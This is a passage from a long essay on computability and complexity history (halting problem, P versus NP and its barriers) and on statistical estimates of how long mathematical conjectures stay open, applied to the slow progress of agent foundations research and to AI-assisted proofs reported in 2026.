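Turing learned of Church's work while preparing his paper for publication, and in August 1936 he added a proof that whatever can be calculated under one definition can be calculated under the other. He outlined a machine that carries out Church's substitutions and showed how to express each step of one of his machines as a calculation in Church's notation.

The claim that these systems capture everything a person can calculate by a mechanical method is now called the Church–Turing thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) reports that every later attempt at an exact definition has picked out the same functions. The logician Georg Kreisel objected in 1965 that this agreement does not rule out a systematic error, since every definition might leave out the same thing. Ackermann's function shows that a natural definition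 can be too narrow. Turing's analysis answers much of Kreisel's objection because it gives a reason to think that nothing is missing. The agreement adds a different kind of support by showing that the result does not depend on Turing's choice of tapes and squares.

Gödel found it remarkable that computability does not depend on the choice of formal system the way provability does. *Principia* can't prove G, for example, but a system with G as an axiom can. The axioms of probability never had such support, because de Finetti's and Kolmogorov's accounts still disagree about infinite lists of events.

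### No procedure decides halting

Once computability was defined, mathematicians could prove that some problems cannot be solved mechanically. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever.

You can't always tell whether a program will halt by running it, because one that is still going after a million steps might stop at the next. A program could, for example, search the whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it found one. In 1936, anyone with a method for deciding whether programs halt could have used it to find out whether the theorem was true.

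Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. One could use H to build another program, D, which takes the description of a program P as input. D uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own description. D then loops forever if P would stop, and stops if P would run forever. The table shows how D behaves alongside three imaginary programs.

| Program | Given the description of P1 | Given the description of P2 | Given the description of P3 |
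|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **stops** | runs forever | stops |
| P2 | stops | **stops** | runs forever |
| P3 | runs forever | runs forever | **runs forever** |
| D | runs forever | runs forever | stops |

D does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from P1 in the first column, from P2 in the second and from P3 in the third. If the table lists every program, D differs from all of them. But D is a program, so it has its own row. Given its own description, D stops if it runs forever and runs forever if it stops. This is impossible, so H cannot exist. Cantor had used the same diagonal method to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

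In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out that neither the name "halting problem" nor this standard proof appears in Turing's paper. Turing wrote about machines that print the digits of a number and asked which of them print digits forever. He considered an argument that reverses the diagonal, as D does, but thought it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

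Turing therefore had an imaginary machine copy the diagonal instead. It tests each machine description in turn to see whether that machine would print digits forever. For the nth description that passes, it works out that machine's nth digit and prints it. If the test works, every step is finite, so this machine prints digits forever and its own description passes. But when it reaches its own description, it has to work out one of its own digits, and its only instruction for doing so is to work out that same digit. It gets stuck and prints nothing more, which contradicts the test's result, so the test cannot exist.

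Turing also showed that no machine can decide whether any given machine ever prints the symbol 0. The halting argument leads to the same result, because one can alter any program so that it prints 0 if and only if it stops.

Turing used this result to answer Hilbert and Ackermann's decision problem. For each machine, he wrote a logical formula meaning that if the machine starts with a blank tape and follows its table, 0 appears on the tape at some step. He proved that the formula has a proof exactly when the machine prints 0. Gödel had shown in his dissertation that the universally valid formulas are the ones that have proofs. A method for deciding whether a formula is universally valid would therefore also determine which machines print 0. No method can do that, so the decision problem is unsolvable.

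Church had published the same answer a few months earlier, in a two-page paper. Neither result determines how long it takes to find a proof when a short one exists. Gödel raised that question in a letter to von Neumann in 1956.

### Eight years, or sixty

It took eight years to answer Hilbert and Ackermann's question. Turing's paper reached the London Mathematical Society on 28 May 1936, little more than a year after Newman's lectures. Church's group had been working on the lambda calculus since about 1932. Seven people did most of the work on the definition and the negative answer: Church, Kleene and Rosser in Princeton, with Gödel as a visitor from Vienna; Turing and Newman in Cambridge; and Post in New York. About ten others, many of them in Göttingen, had solved special cases.

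To settle the decision problem, mathematicians needed a definition of computability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gödel's 1931 theorem was already enough to show that the problem has no solution, but nobody noticed until Martin Davis pointed it out in 1965. In the early 1920s, Post had already devised a system that corresponds to Turing's universal machine and argued that a related decision problem was unsolvable, but his account did not appear until 1965.

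Earlier starting dates give much longer waits:

| Starting point | Years until 1936 |
|---|---|
| Cantor proves that there are more real numbers than whole numbers (1874) | 62 |
| Frege publishes a formal logic of "all" and "some" (1879) | 57 |
| Hilbert asks for a process to test equations (1900) | 36 |
| Hilbert calls for a study of what "decidable in finitely many operations" means (1917) | 19 |
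| Hilbert and Ackermann state the decision problem in their textbook (1928) | 8 |

The total wait runs from the first statement of a problem, so it does not start with Gottfried Leibniz, Cantor or Frege, none of whom asked for a definition of mechanical procedure. Leibniz hoped in 1685 that people would one day settle disputes by calculation. Cantor and Frege supplied tools, as Taniyama and Shimura did for Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1900 Hilbert wanted a particular process and assumed that people would recognize one.

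1928 is a fair starting date for the decision problem in its exact form, although Behmann had described the general problem in 1921 and Hilbert's group had worked on it since. For the definition of computability, 1917 is fairer, because Hilbert said then that the concept of decidability needed study in its own right. The definition therefore took 19 years, until 1936. Measured the same way, the gap for the consistency proof was 31 years, from Hilbert's request in 1900 to 1931, when Gödel showed that the request could not be fully met.

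Even 19 years may be a low estimate for a field with no earlier work to build on. By 1917 Hilbert had Frege's logic, Cantor's diagonal method and the three volumes of *Principia*. Clerks had also been calculating by fixed rules for centuries, so people could agree on what a definition of computability had to cover.

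## P versus NP, open since 1971

Church and Turing proved that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it is provable. A program can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every string up to that length, but this would take far too long. In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann to ask how much faster a machine could do it. If the number of steps grew only like n or n², he wrote, machines could completely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. The letter became widely known only in the 1980s.

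P versus NP is the modern form of Gödel's question. It asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Stephen Cook stated it in Toronto in 1971, and Leonid Levin, working independently in the Soviet Union, published the same ideas in 1973. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reviewed its prospects in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Fortnow considers it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof.

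### Finding and checking

Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group known as a clique. If someone names 300 people, a computer can check the claim by looking up 44,850 pairs. Finding such a group is much harder. Even among 1,000 users, the number of possible groups of 300 has 264 digits. Some methods are faster than trying every group, but every known method that always works becomes impractically slow as the network grows.

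A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of its input. At a billion steps a second, when n is 100, a program that takes n³ steps finishes in a thousandth of a second, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 40 trillion years.

P is the set of yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the set of questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does this network contain a clique of k people?" is in NP, because a list of the k people is such evidence. Every question in P is also in NP, since a program that can answer the question in polynomial time needs no evidence. Nobody knows whether NP also contains questions that are not in P.

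Cook proved that one can translate every question in NP into a case of satisfiability, the problem of whether a given logical formula is true for some choice of "true" and "false" for its variables. A program that checks evidence in polynomial time takes a limited number of steps, so a formula of manageable length can describe its whole run, much as Turing's formulas described his machines. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some piece of evidence would make the program answer "yes".

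Satisfiability questions can in turn become questions about cliques. Take the formula

(A or B) and (not A or B) and (A or not B).

We can represent each of the six entries in the brackets as a person. Two people are friends if their entries come from different brackets and do not contradict each other the way "A" and "not A" do. A clique of three therefore contains one entry from each bracket, with no contradictions, and making those entries true makes the formula true. Here the A in the first bracket, the B in the second and the A in the third form a clique, so the formula is true when A and B are both true. If we add a fourth bracket, (not A or not B), there is no clique of four and the formula cannot be made true.

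A fast method for finding cliques would therefore give a fast method for satisfiability, and so for everything in NP. Questions in NP with this property are called NP-complete, and either all of them have polynomial-time methods or none do. Richard Karp listed 21 of them in 1972, and Fortnow puts the current number in the tens of thousands, including versions of route planning and map colouring.

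### Why a precise question stayed open

A single fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would prove P = NP. Most researchers expect that P ≠ NP, and proving this requires ruling out every possible algorithm. Fortnow points out that this includes every neural network with every possible setting of its weights.

Many researchers have tried to prove P ≠ NP using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that compute "and", "or" and "not". If some problem in NP needs a number of gates that grows faster than any polynomial, then P ≠ NP. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that most functions need large circuits, because there are far more functions than small circuits. With ten inputs, for example, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different yes-or-no functions. But this counting argument doesn't identify a hard function in NP. The best proven lower bounds for explicitly described functions are only a little above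 three gates per input, according to Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*.

The field of computational complexity has grown up around such questions. Few of its researchers attack P versus NP directly, and most work on related problems where they can hope for results. But the field is far larger than agent foundations, and P versus NP remains unsolved 55 years after it was precisely stated. Agent foundations could therefore have stayed stuck even with precise questions and many more researchers.

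Complexity theorists have also proved three theorems, called barriers, about why their methods fail.

### Relativization

Turing's diagonal argument rules out every program at once, so it was an obvious method to try. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used it to prove that programs with more time can solve more problems. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed why the method is not enough to settle P versus NP.

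They studied programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question in a single step. The diagonal argument still works if every program has the same oracle, because it doesn't depend on how the programs work inside. A proof that still holds whichever oracle is added is said to relativize. If a proof of P ≠ NP relativized, P and NP would differ no matter which oracle the programs had.

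Baker, Gill and Solovay found an oracle with which P and NP are equal. It answers any question that an ordinary program could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. An exhaustive search takes a huge amount of time but little memory, because it can erase each candidate before trying the next. If checking a candidate requires consulting the oracle, the search can compute the oracle's answer itself within the same memory limit. The oracle can therefore answer the question that the whole search would settle, so a program can solve any problem in NP with one query to it.

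They also found an oracle with which P and NP differ. This oracle contains a hidden list of strings of zeros and ones, and answers only whether a given string is on it. The problem is to decide whether the list contains any string of length n. A "yes" is easy to check, because anyone who knows such a string can ask the oracle whether it is on the list.

To make the question hard to answer, we write the list so that it defeats each polynomial-time program in turn. Suppose a program takes at most n³ steps, and we run it for n = 100. We leave every string of length 100 that it looks up off the list. It can look up at most a million of the roughly 10³⁰ such strings. If it answers that the list has no string of this length, we add one that it never looked up. If it answers that there is one, we add none. Either way, the program is wrong. For the next program, we choose a greater length, beyond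 that of any string earlier programs looked up, so that the earlier results still stand.

P equals NP when programs can consult the memory oracle, but not when they can consult the secret list. A proof that settles the question either way therefore has to use some fact about real computation that can fail when programs have an oracle.

### Natural proofs

In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found an obstacle to proofs about circuits. Such a proof typically describes a property that makes a function complicated, then shows that a particular function in NP has the property and no function with a small circuit does. Razborov and Rudich called a proof natural if most functions have the property and a program can test for it quickly, given a table of all the function's values. The main circuit proofs of the time were natural.

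Cryptographers, however, rely on functions that have small circuits but whose tables look random. A natural proof that NP needs large circuits would give a fast way to tell these functions from truly random ones, because a random function would usually have the property and a function with a small circuit never would. Such a proof would therefore break cryptography that most researchers believe to be secure. Unlike the theorem about oracles, this barrier depends on the unproved assumption that this cryptography is secure.

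Diagonal arguments avoid the natural proofs barrier because they don't need a property that most functions share. They construct one function that no circuit on a given list computes.

### Algebrization

Around 1990, researchers found a way past the oracle barrier by turning logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", then "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These expressions also have values for other numbers. When x is 2 and y is 3, "x and y" is 6, which means nothing in logic but can help catch errors in a long calculation. Researchers used such values to prove several major theorems that fail for some oracles.

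In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson strengthened the oracles to match. Programs can also query a polynomial that agrees with the oracle when its inputs are 0s and 1s. The theorems from around 1990 still hold with these oracles, but P and NP are equal with some of them and different with others. Turning logic into arithmetic is therefore not enough to settle P versus NP either.

### Whether barriers count as progress

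The three barriers can save people years on attempts that cannot succeed, though none of them shows which method would work. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, writes that researchers want a barrier to prove that the known techniques will fail, so that they know to look for new ones.

In 2010 Ryan Williams found a new method that avoids all three barriers. He combined a diagonal argument with a slightly faster algorithm for satisfiability to prove a limit on what a restricted type of circuit can compute. The problem he proved hard for these circuits came from a class much larger than NP, so the result is still far from a proof that P ≠ NP.

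The obstacle from Löb's theorem is a similar barrier in agent foundations. It rules out a family of designs for agents that trust their successors. If barriers count as progress in complexity theory, this result should too, although it applies to one model of an agent and the general problem has no agreed statement.

### What experts expected

Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, polled researchers about P versus NP three times. The last column gives the share of those who answered the timing question.

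| Poll | Expected P ≠ NP | Expected P = NP | Expected an answer before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 61% | 9% | 62% |
| 2012 | 83% | 9% | 53% |
| 2019 | 88% | 12% | 66% |

Much of the rise in the first column came from a drop in the number of respondents with no opinion, which was 22 out of 100 in 2002. Expectations about timing hardly changed in 17 years. The respondents were volunteers, so small changes mean little.

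Gasarch's forecasts for another problem suggest that even experts know little about when a problem will be solved. In 2006 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011. In January 2026 he thought a proof would take another 10 to 20 years, but it came in less than a year.

### Unique games and small memories

In June 2026 Fortnow wrote that nobody had a viable approach to P versus NP. He advised people who wanted to solve it to start with a far easier problem, proving that no algorithm solves satisfiability in about n² steps, and added that they would fail at that too. The Chinese outlet 新智元 recounts this in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案* (2026). Over the next six months, AI systems settled several of the best-known problems related to P versus NP.

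OpenAI released proofs of two of them on 6 October, among hundreds of other results. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle with many rules such as "x is three hours later than y", where x and y are positions on a clock. If all the rules can hold, the puzzle is easy, because a guess for one position determines those linked to it. The conjecture is that, if the clock has enough hours, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to tell puzzles in which only 99 percent of the rules can hold from puzzles in which at most 1 percent can.

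The conjecture matters for approximate solutions. One example is splitting a social network into two groups with as many friendships as possible between them. A method from 1995 always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first impressions of his wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper almost unreadable without AI help, and its central construction was unlike any that specialists had considered. Lean had checked the proof before any human understood it.

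The other result was L = BPL, which concerns programs with so little memory that they can store only a few positions in their input. One way to escape from a maze with so little memory is to walk at random, remembering only your current position. L = BPL means that whatever such programs can do with randomness, they can also do without it, using only a constant factor more memory. OpenAI first published the proof without a Lean version and added one by mid-October, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026).

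Neither the unique games result nor L = BPL rules out a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem. The unique games result concerns which problems are as hard as NP, and those problems are all easy if P = NP. L = BPL means that two kinds of program are equally powerful. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) wrote the next day that nothing in the release brought P versus NP any closer to being solved, and that the AI had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given.

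### A faster algorithm for satisfiability

In late October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had treated as a stronger form of P ≠ NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It states that for some number c above zero, every algorithm for satisfiability takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on formulas with n variables and three entries in each bracket.

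The new algorithm beats this for every c once n is large enough. Ignoring smaller factors, it takes 2 to the power of C × n × (log log n)/√(log n) steps, where C is a constant. The fraction shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers everything that could fit in a computer.

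The refutation also has weaker consequences for other NP problems than the translations between problems might suggest, because translating a route-planning problem into satisfiability adds so many variables that the gain disappears. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem are as slow as before. Extending the gain to all of NP would require a vastly faster algorithm for satisfiability, and P = NP would require a faster one still. But a widely used assumption about what computers cannot do was false, and Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent.

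### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. The problem reduces to comparing two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In a larger grid, both add up products that take one number from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign.

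A grid with 20 rows has about 2.4 quintillion such products. Because of the minus signs, subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can turn most of the grid into zeros in roughly n³ steps, or 8,000 for 20 rows. This doesn't work for the permanent, for which the best known methods take about 2ⁿ steps.

VP consists, roughly, of the polynomials computable with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. Valiant proved that the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP over numbers for which 1 + 1 is not 0. If 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant. In all other cases, separating VP from VNP means showing that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent.

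Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). Leaving out the constant, this equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). The exponent is 10 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and keeps growing, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's slightly weaker bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and also grows faster than any polynomial. For over forty years nobody had proved a bound for the permanent above about n² log n, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The two companies published less than four hours apart, and both supplied Lean proofs.

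Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks both proofs compress the computation and then finish with a diagonal argument. Diagonalization should let the proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier, since they do not depend on a property that most polynomials have. He could not yet explain how they avoid the algebraic counterpart of the oracle barrier.

People had expected a proof to come from algebraic geometry. In 2001 Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed using it to separate the permanent from the determinant, as a step towards P ≠ NP. Mathematicians developed this programme for 25 years, but Fortnow finds essentially no algebraic geometry in Anthropic's proof. The proof does use other older tools, including Volker Strassen's work on matrix multiplication.

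P versus NP remains open because ordinary programs can do things that addition and multiplication alone may not allow. Fortnow illustrates the difference with two similar problems. Trying random numbers quickly shows whether an algebraic circuit always gives zero, since a nonzero polynomial is zero at relatively few points. Deciding whether a logical formula is always false is as hard as satisfiability. Such a formula can be true for just one of 2ⁿ assignments, which random trials would almost certainly miss.

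### A public swarm of agents

Since 22 November, anyone has been able to watch AI agents work on P versus NP on a website run by Brilliant, a company that makes design tools. Maier describes 117 agents at work after about twenty hours, with 457 lemmas checked in Lean and five claims refuted.

The agents work on six programmes. One searches for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and another follows Williams's method of deriving circuit lower bounds from faster algorithms. A third develops arguments on paper, and a fourth translates the arguments that survive into Lean. The fifth looks only for counterexamples, and the sixth tests each new idea against the three barriers. Outsiders can also prove open steps, and 38 outsiders have contributed 48 proofs.

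The results so far are small, and none of the six programmes has reached a major milestone. A typical lemma states that in a circuit of the smallest possible size, a certain kind of internal wire feeds at most two gates. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it is new or useful. Agents also judge which routes are promising and which barriers block them. Maier suggests watching for a result that complexity theorists recognize as new, since the number of lemmas measures only activity.

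### How far away a proof is

Aaronson and Fortnow drew opposite conclusions from the events of autumn 2026. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". The day before, OpenAI had proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers grows essentially like n^(9/4). Researchers had long known how to find faster methods, but the result also showed that no method gets close to n² steps, and Aaronson had expected proving this to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

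Fortnow still does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". He compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. The reader added that people once had equally good reason to despair of proving the Kepler conjecture, because a proof had to account for every possible way of packing spheres.

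Fortnow argues from the lack of any good approach, but Fermat's Last Theorem had no promising approach in 1984 either. Aaronson is extrapolating from proofs about addition and multiplication to programs that can do much more. After the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, his confidence that P ≠ NP had risen only to 96 percent, still lower than it was before October.

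## How long famous conjectures stay open

Fermat's Last Theorem and P versus NP are famous partly because they stayed open for so long, which makes them a poor guide to how long a hard problem usually takes. Longer lists of conjectures should be a better guide.

In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland wrote in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had a roughly 50 percent chance of being solved by 2024. They based this on how long 18 famous problems had taken to solve. Critics objected that the sample included only solved problems and that the number of mathematicians had grown over the centuries. Hisano and Sornette responded with a larger list that included open conjectures.

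### A constant chance per year

Hisano and Sornette started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and dropped 16 whose dates they could not establish. Of the remaining 144, mathematicians had proved or refuted 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2 percent a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population.

Hisano and Sornette then simulated lists of conjectures, adding conjectures at this growing rate and giving each one a random waiting time until it was solved. They looked for the pattern of waiting times that best reproduced the real list, including the proportion still open. The simplest pattern has a constant hazard rate, meaning that a problem that is still open has the same chance of being solved every year. A constant hazard rate of 0.01, or about 1% per year, fitted about as well as anything else they tried.

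The list was too short to distinguish a constant rate from three other patterns, and about half a dozen of the solved conjectures did not fit a constant rate well. The version published in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* has a cautious title, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013).

Their best guess for P versus NP was a 41 percent chance of a solution by 2024. An annual hazard rate of 0.01 gives this figure over the 53 years from 1971 to 2024, but by 2012 the first 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. If the hazard rate is constant, a problem's age doesn't affect its chance of being solved in any given year, so the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was only 11 percent.

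### Counting problems that are still open

The current age of an open conjecture is only a lower bound on the time it will take to resolve. Statisticians call such an observation "censored". Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

The Adams, Weil, Burnside and Heawood conjectures took an average of 42.5 years to prove. We can add two problems that were open in 2012, P versus NP (then 41 years old) and the Riemann hypothesis (then 153 years old). At each age when a problem was solved, the Kaplan–Meier method counts only the problems known to have stayed open until then.

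| Age in years | Event | Problems open until then | Estimated share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Proof of Adams | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 24 | Proof of Weil | 5 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 41 | P versus NP leaves the count unsolved | 4 | 67% |
| 60 | Proof of Burnside | 3 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 78 | Proof of Heawood | 2 | 44% × 1/2 = 22% |

P versus NP counts as a problem that stayed open for its first 41 years, and has no effect on the estimate after that. Dividing the number of solutions by the total time that all six problems spent open gives a constant hazard rate. Four solutions in 364 years is a rate of 1.1 percent a year, or an average wait of 91 years. Six problems are far too few for a reliable estimate, but including the two open ones more than doubles the average wait.

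AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected a longer list of conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020, and analyzed them with the Kaplan–Meier method. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports that the results closely fit a constant hazard rate with a half-life of 117 years, the time in which mathematicians would solve half of a set of open problems.

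### Averages and half-lives

AI Impacts reports a half-life of "about 100 years", and Hisano and Sornette give an average wait of 100 years. An average wait is longer than a half-life because the few problems that stay open for centuries pull the average up. If an open problem is equally likely to be solved in any given year, the half-life is about 0.69 times the average wait, so an average wait of 100 years corresponds to a half-life of about 69 years.

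| | Hisano and Sornette | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate per year | 1% | 0.59% |
| Half-life | 69 years | 117 years |
| Average wait | 100 years | 169 years |
| Chance of a solution within 12 years | 11% | 7% |

Hisano and Sornette's estimate of the rate at which mathematicians solve conjectures is about 1.7 times AI Impacts' estimate. Both groups took their conjectures from Wikipedia, so estimates can be quite different even when their sources are similar.

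### Twelve years without an answer

Twelve years have passed since MIRI's 2014 agenda. If its questions were like the conjectures on these lists, each would have had a 7 to 11 percent chance of being answered by now, so even an ordinary, solvable question would probably still be open.

Suppose that in 2014 someone thought a question on the agenda was equally likely to be ordinary or hopeless, meaning that MIRI's approach would never answer it. Twelve years without an answer would be certain if the question were hopeless, and 89 percent likely if it were ordinary. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is hopeless rises from 50 percent to 1/(1 + 0.89), or 53 percent. With AI Impacts' figure, it rises to 52 percent. If ordinary problems took five years on average, it would rise to 92 percent.

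The agenda contained several questions, and a string of failures is stronger evidence than one. If four problems are independent, the probability that all of them are still open after 12 years is 62 percent at Hisano and Sornette's rate, or 75 percent at AI Impacts' rate. Someone who began with even odds that all four were ordinary or all four were hopeless would now put the probability that they are hopeless at 57 to 62 percent. But the agenda's questions are not really independent, because the same few people worked on them and one missing idea could hold up all four, so a joint failure is less surprising than this calculation suggests.

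One can also treat the hazard rate itself as uncertain and lower it after each year of failure, as Davidson does in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report on when AI might match humans at almost all mental work. In his preferred version, a first-year chance of success of 1 in N becomes 1 in (N + n) after n years of failure. He uses 1 in 170 for notable mathematical conjectures, which is almost exactly AI Impacts' rate. Twelve years of failure lower this only to 1 in 182, because anyone who starts with such a low estimate already expects a long wait. A starting chance of 1 in 2 would have fallen to 1 in 14.

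### What the lists leave out

A conjecture that someone settles within a few months rarely gets a Wikipedia entry. Hisano and Sornette found signs of this in their data, which contained too few waits of a few years to a few decades. Leaving out easy conjectures makes the typical wait look longer than it is. Twelve years of failure may therefore be stronger evidence against agent foundations than the figures of 89 to 93 percent imply.

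To reduce this problem, Hisano and Sornette ignored waits of less than 20 years when they fitted their models. Their data therefore say almost nothing about the first 12 years of a problem's life. The four patterns they fitted give very different chances of a solution in that period:

| Pattern of waiting times | Chance of a solution within 12 years |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 11% |
| Lognormal | 8% |
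| Inverse Gaussian | 0.1% |
| Burr | 47% |

If the Burr pattern is right, mathematicians solve many problems early, but the rest can stay open for many centuries. Twelve years of failure would then raise the probability that a single question is hopeless from 50 to 65 percent.

Kang and colleagues' full list of about 60 proved conjectures lets us check the waiting times without choosing a pattern. The average wait was 55 years, and half of the conjectures were proved within 33 years. Only ten were proved within 12 years, even though the list leaves out conjectures that are still open. But the list probably leaves out easy conjectures too, so it can't rule out the Burr pattern.

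Bergal points out a bias in the opposite direction. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. The forgotten unsolved conjectures would include some of the longest waits, so leaving them out would make the typical wait look too short. Recently solved conjectures may also be easier to remember, which could have a similar effect.

There are more mathematicians now than in the past, so past waits probably overstate how long new conjectures will stay open, but it is unclear by how much. Kang and colleagues found no significant change in the time to proof between 1960 and 2019, possibly because more mathematicians also state more conjectures, so each one may get no more attention than before. Agent foundations has had only about four publicly visible researchers at a time, while a famous conjecture is known to a whole field. The solution rates from these lists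 are therefore probably too high for agent foundations, which makes its 12 years without an answer even less surprising.

The lists contain no problems of definition, which probably makes the estimated waits too short for agent foundations, though this is a guess that can't be checked against the lists. A false conjecture stops being an open problem when someone refutes it, but a badly chosen question about definitions may have no answer, and there may be no way to prove that it has none. Bergal suggests applying the results to theoretical problems in AI only to the extent that those problems resemble mathematical ones. Davidson rates conjectures as the least informative of the four reference classes he uses in his forecast.

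### Whether old problems are harder

Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, point out a conflict between two ways of forecasting when a problem will be solved. One assumes a constant hazard rate, so the chance of a solution in the next year doesn't depend on the problem's age. The other assumes that you hear about the problem at a random moment between its statement and its solution. There is then a 75 percent chance that this moment falls in the first three quarters of that period, in which case the problem will stay open for at least another third of its current age.

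A problem that has been open for 87 years would then have a 75 percent chance of lasting at least 29 more. Hisano and Sornette's constant rate of 1 percent a year gives the same result at that age, but the two methods give different results for older problems. A problem open for 300 years has a 75 percent chance of lasting another century by the random-moment argument, but only 37 percent at the constant rate.

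Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, reach the same formula from a different starting point. They assume almost nothing about how often an event happens, and require the answer to be the same whether time is measured in days or years. The chance that a problem open for T years stays open for another t years is then T/(T + t).

Under this rule, the estimate depends heavily on the starting date. If we count from MIRI's 2014 agenda, logical uncertainty has been open for 12 years and has a 50 percent chance of a full answer in the next 12. If we count from I. J. Good's work in 1950, the chance over the same period is 14 percent. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does badly when little time has passed and there is already good reason to expect a long wait. Both conditions apply to the count from 2014, so 50 percent is probably much too high.

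Older problems can be harder as a group even if each problem's yearly chance of being solved never changes. Suppose half of a set of problems each have a 5 percent chance of being solved each year, and the other half have a 0.5 percent chance. The average chance is 2.75 percent at first. After 50 years, mathematicians have solved most of the easier problems, and the average for those still open is about 0.9 percent. Growth in the number of mathematicians would push the rate up. The two effects could roughly cancel out, so a constant rate may fit the lists even if it isn't true of any particular problem.

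### A forecast for 206 open conjectures

Nuño Sempere (2023), on his blog *Measure is unceasing*, set up a test of whether age matters. He collected 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia and forecast how many mathematicians would solve, using only the age of each one. His method was Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a problem that has been open for n years a 1 in n + 2 chance of a solution in the next year. A constant hazard rate predicts fewer solutions:

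| Period | Sempere's 90% range | Expected at Hisano and Sornette's rate | Expected at AI Impacts' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 | 20 | 12 |

The three-year period ended around the start of 2026, so a count for those years would still mostly measure human mathematics, as do all the estimates above. The longer periods run until 2028 and 2033, so they will include the dozens of open problems that, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AI systems solved within a few months, alone or with human mathematicians.

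## Old problems settled with AI in 2026

The historical rates of 0.59 and 1 percent a year come from problems that people worked on without much help from AI. In 2026 AI systems, alone or with mathematicians, began to settle famous open problems. The table lists five of them. The Algorithmic Bridge counts the Maxwell conjecture, about the points where the forces from fixed electric charges cancel out, among the results of one month.

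| Problem | Stated | Settled in 2026 | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November (proved) | 167 |
| Maxwell conjecture | 1873 | July (refuted) | 153 |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July (refuted) | 87 |
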